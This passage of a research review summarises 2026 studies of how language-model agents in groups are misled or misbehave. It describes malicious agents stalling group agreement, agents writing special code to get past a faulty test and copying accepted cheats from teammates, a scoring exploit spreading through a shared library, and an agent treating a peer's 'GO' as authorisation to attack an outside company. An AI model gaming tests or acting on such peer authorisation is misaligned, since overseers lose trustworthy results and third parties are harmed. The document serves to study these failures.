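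Sinha and colleagues also found that 57% of agents that met one Red agent reached a billboard, compared with 95% of those that met several. The extra contact may not have caused the difference, because agents that are lost for longer meet more Red agents. The count also includes billboards that agents reached by accident.

### Groups that can't agree

Malicious members can harm a group without getting anyone to believe them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of language models choose a number between 0 and 50. Any number was acceptable as long as every honest agent ended up with it and at least one of them had started with it. For up to 50 rounds, the agents sent each other proposals and reasons, and the game stopped early if two thirds voted to stop.

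In experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, only 42% of groups agreed on a number even when they had no malicious members. The rate was 67% for groups using Qwen3-14B and 16% for those using the smaller Qwen3-8B. Agreement became rarer when one to four malicious agents joined eight honest ones. These groups mostly ran out of time, and hardly ever settled on a corrupted number.

The voting rule makes this kind of sabotage easy, because with four malicious agents among twelve, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop. Even in groups with no malicious agents, telling Qwen3-14B agents that there might be some reduced the success rate from 75% to 59%.

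Classical algorithms for this problem guarantee agreement if there are few enough traitors. It therefore seems safer to have an ordinary program collect the agents' answers and apply a fixed rule than to let the agents negotiate. A vote can still go wrong if the agents share gaps in their knowledge. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual members. With most models, the groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time after discussion, although a single agent with all the facts almost always did.

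### Bad examples

An agent can also lead others astray without advising them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language models programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them to report such a problem and not to write special code to get past a test, but some wrote such code anyway.

OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, the agents could read their teammates' earlier programs, which were labelled "accepted" if they had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest programs.

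The contrast between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of the example, because team members had also read a sentence saying that programs that pass the visible tests are accepted. That sentence alone led 44% of single agents to cheat. In a later experiment that included that sentence throughout, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

The teammate's program really did pass the test and nobody misdescribed it, so the cheat wasn't false advice. This makes it harder to defend against, because a student that judges teachers by results would see that the cheat worked and trust the cheater more. Explicit advice didn't increase cheating. When the cheater also recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing.

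Marking the cheat as wrong reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, but that the example also gives them a working method, which they can still use after it has been rejected.

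Warnings worked well if they came early. In one experiment, an honest agent named the faulty test and repeated the rule in a chat message. This reduced cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but only to 82% once the cheat had been accepted. In another experiment, where one teammate had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

The effect faded when the conversation ended. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, even though they saw no new cheats. Agents that had seen no cheats did so 32% of the time. A fresh agent that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

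Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where no agent's work carried a label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, though, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

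Cheating has also spread between agents without a planted cheater. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind report on 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to exploit the scoring system, and the trick spread through a shared library and then through messages. Some agents objected, but others gave in to competitive pressure.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test used a file store as a message board. According to Robinson and colleagues, one agent reasoned that it shouldn't attack an outside company's systems, but then treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation and ran the code. It is hard to say how much such messages matter. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

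### Do newer models do better?

Anthropic tested whether several generations of its models could spot a liar. A student made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the student that a scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted what honest scouts had said. Newer models did better. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of two Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 was also the exception in the test with scattered facts, where its groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. It was therefore both harder to fool and more willing to listen to a lone member with good evidence, a combination that greater suspicion alone would not produce.

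Other recent results support this. *Correction or Manipulation?* found that only OpenAI's GPT-6 models were good at telling correction from manipulation. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The low success rates reported by Berdoz and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues come from small Qwen3 models, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

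Newer models aren't always safer students. After one accepted cheat, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time, compared with 86% for the much older gpt-4.1 and 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Rankings also change between tests. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5.
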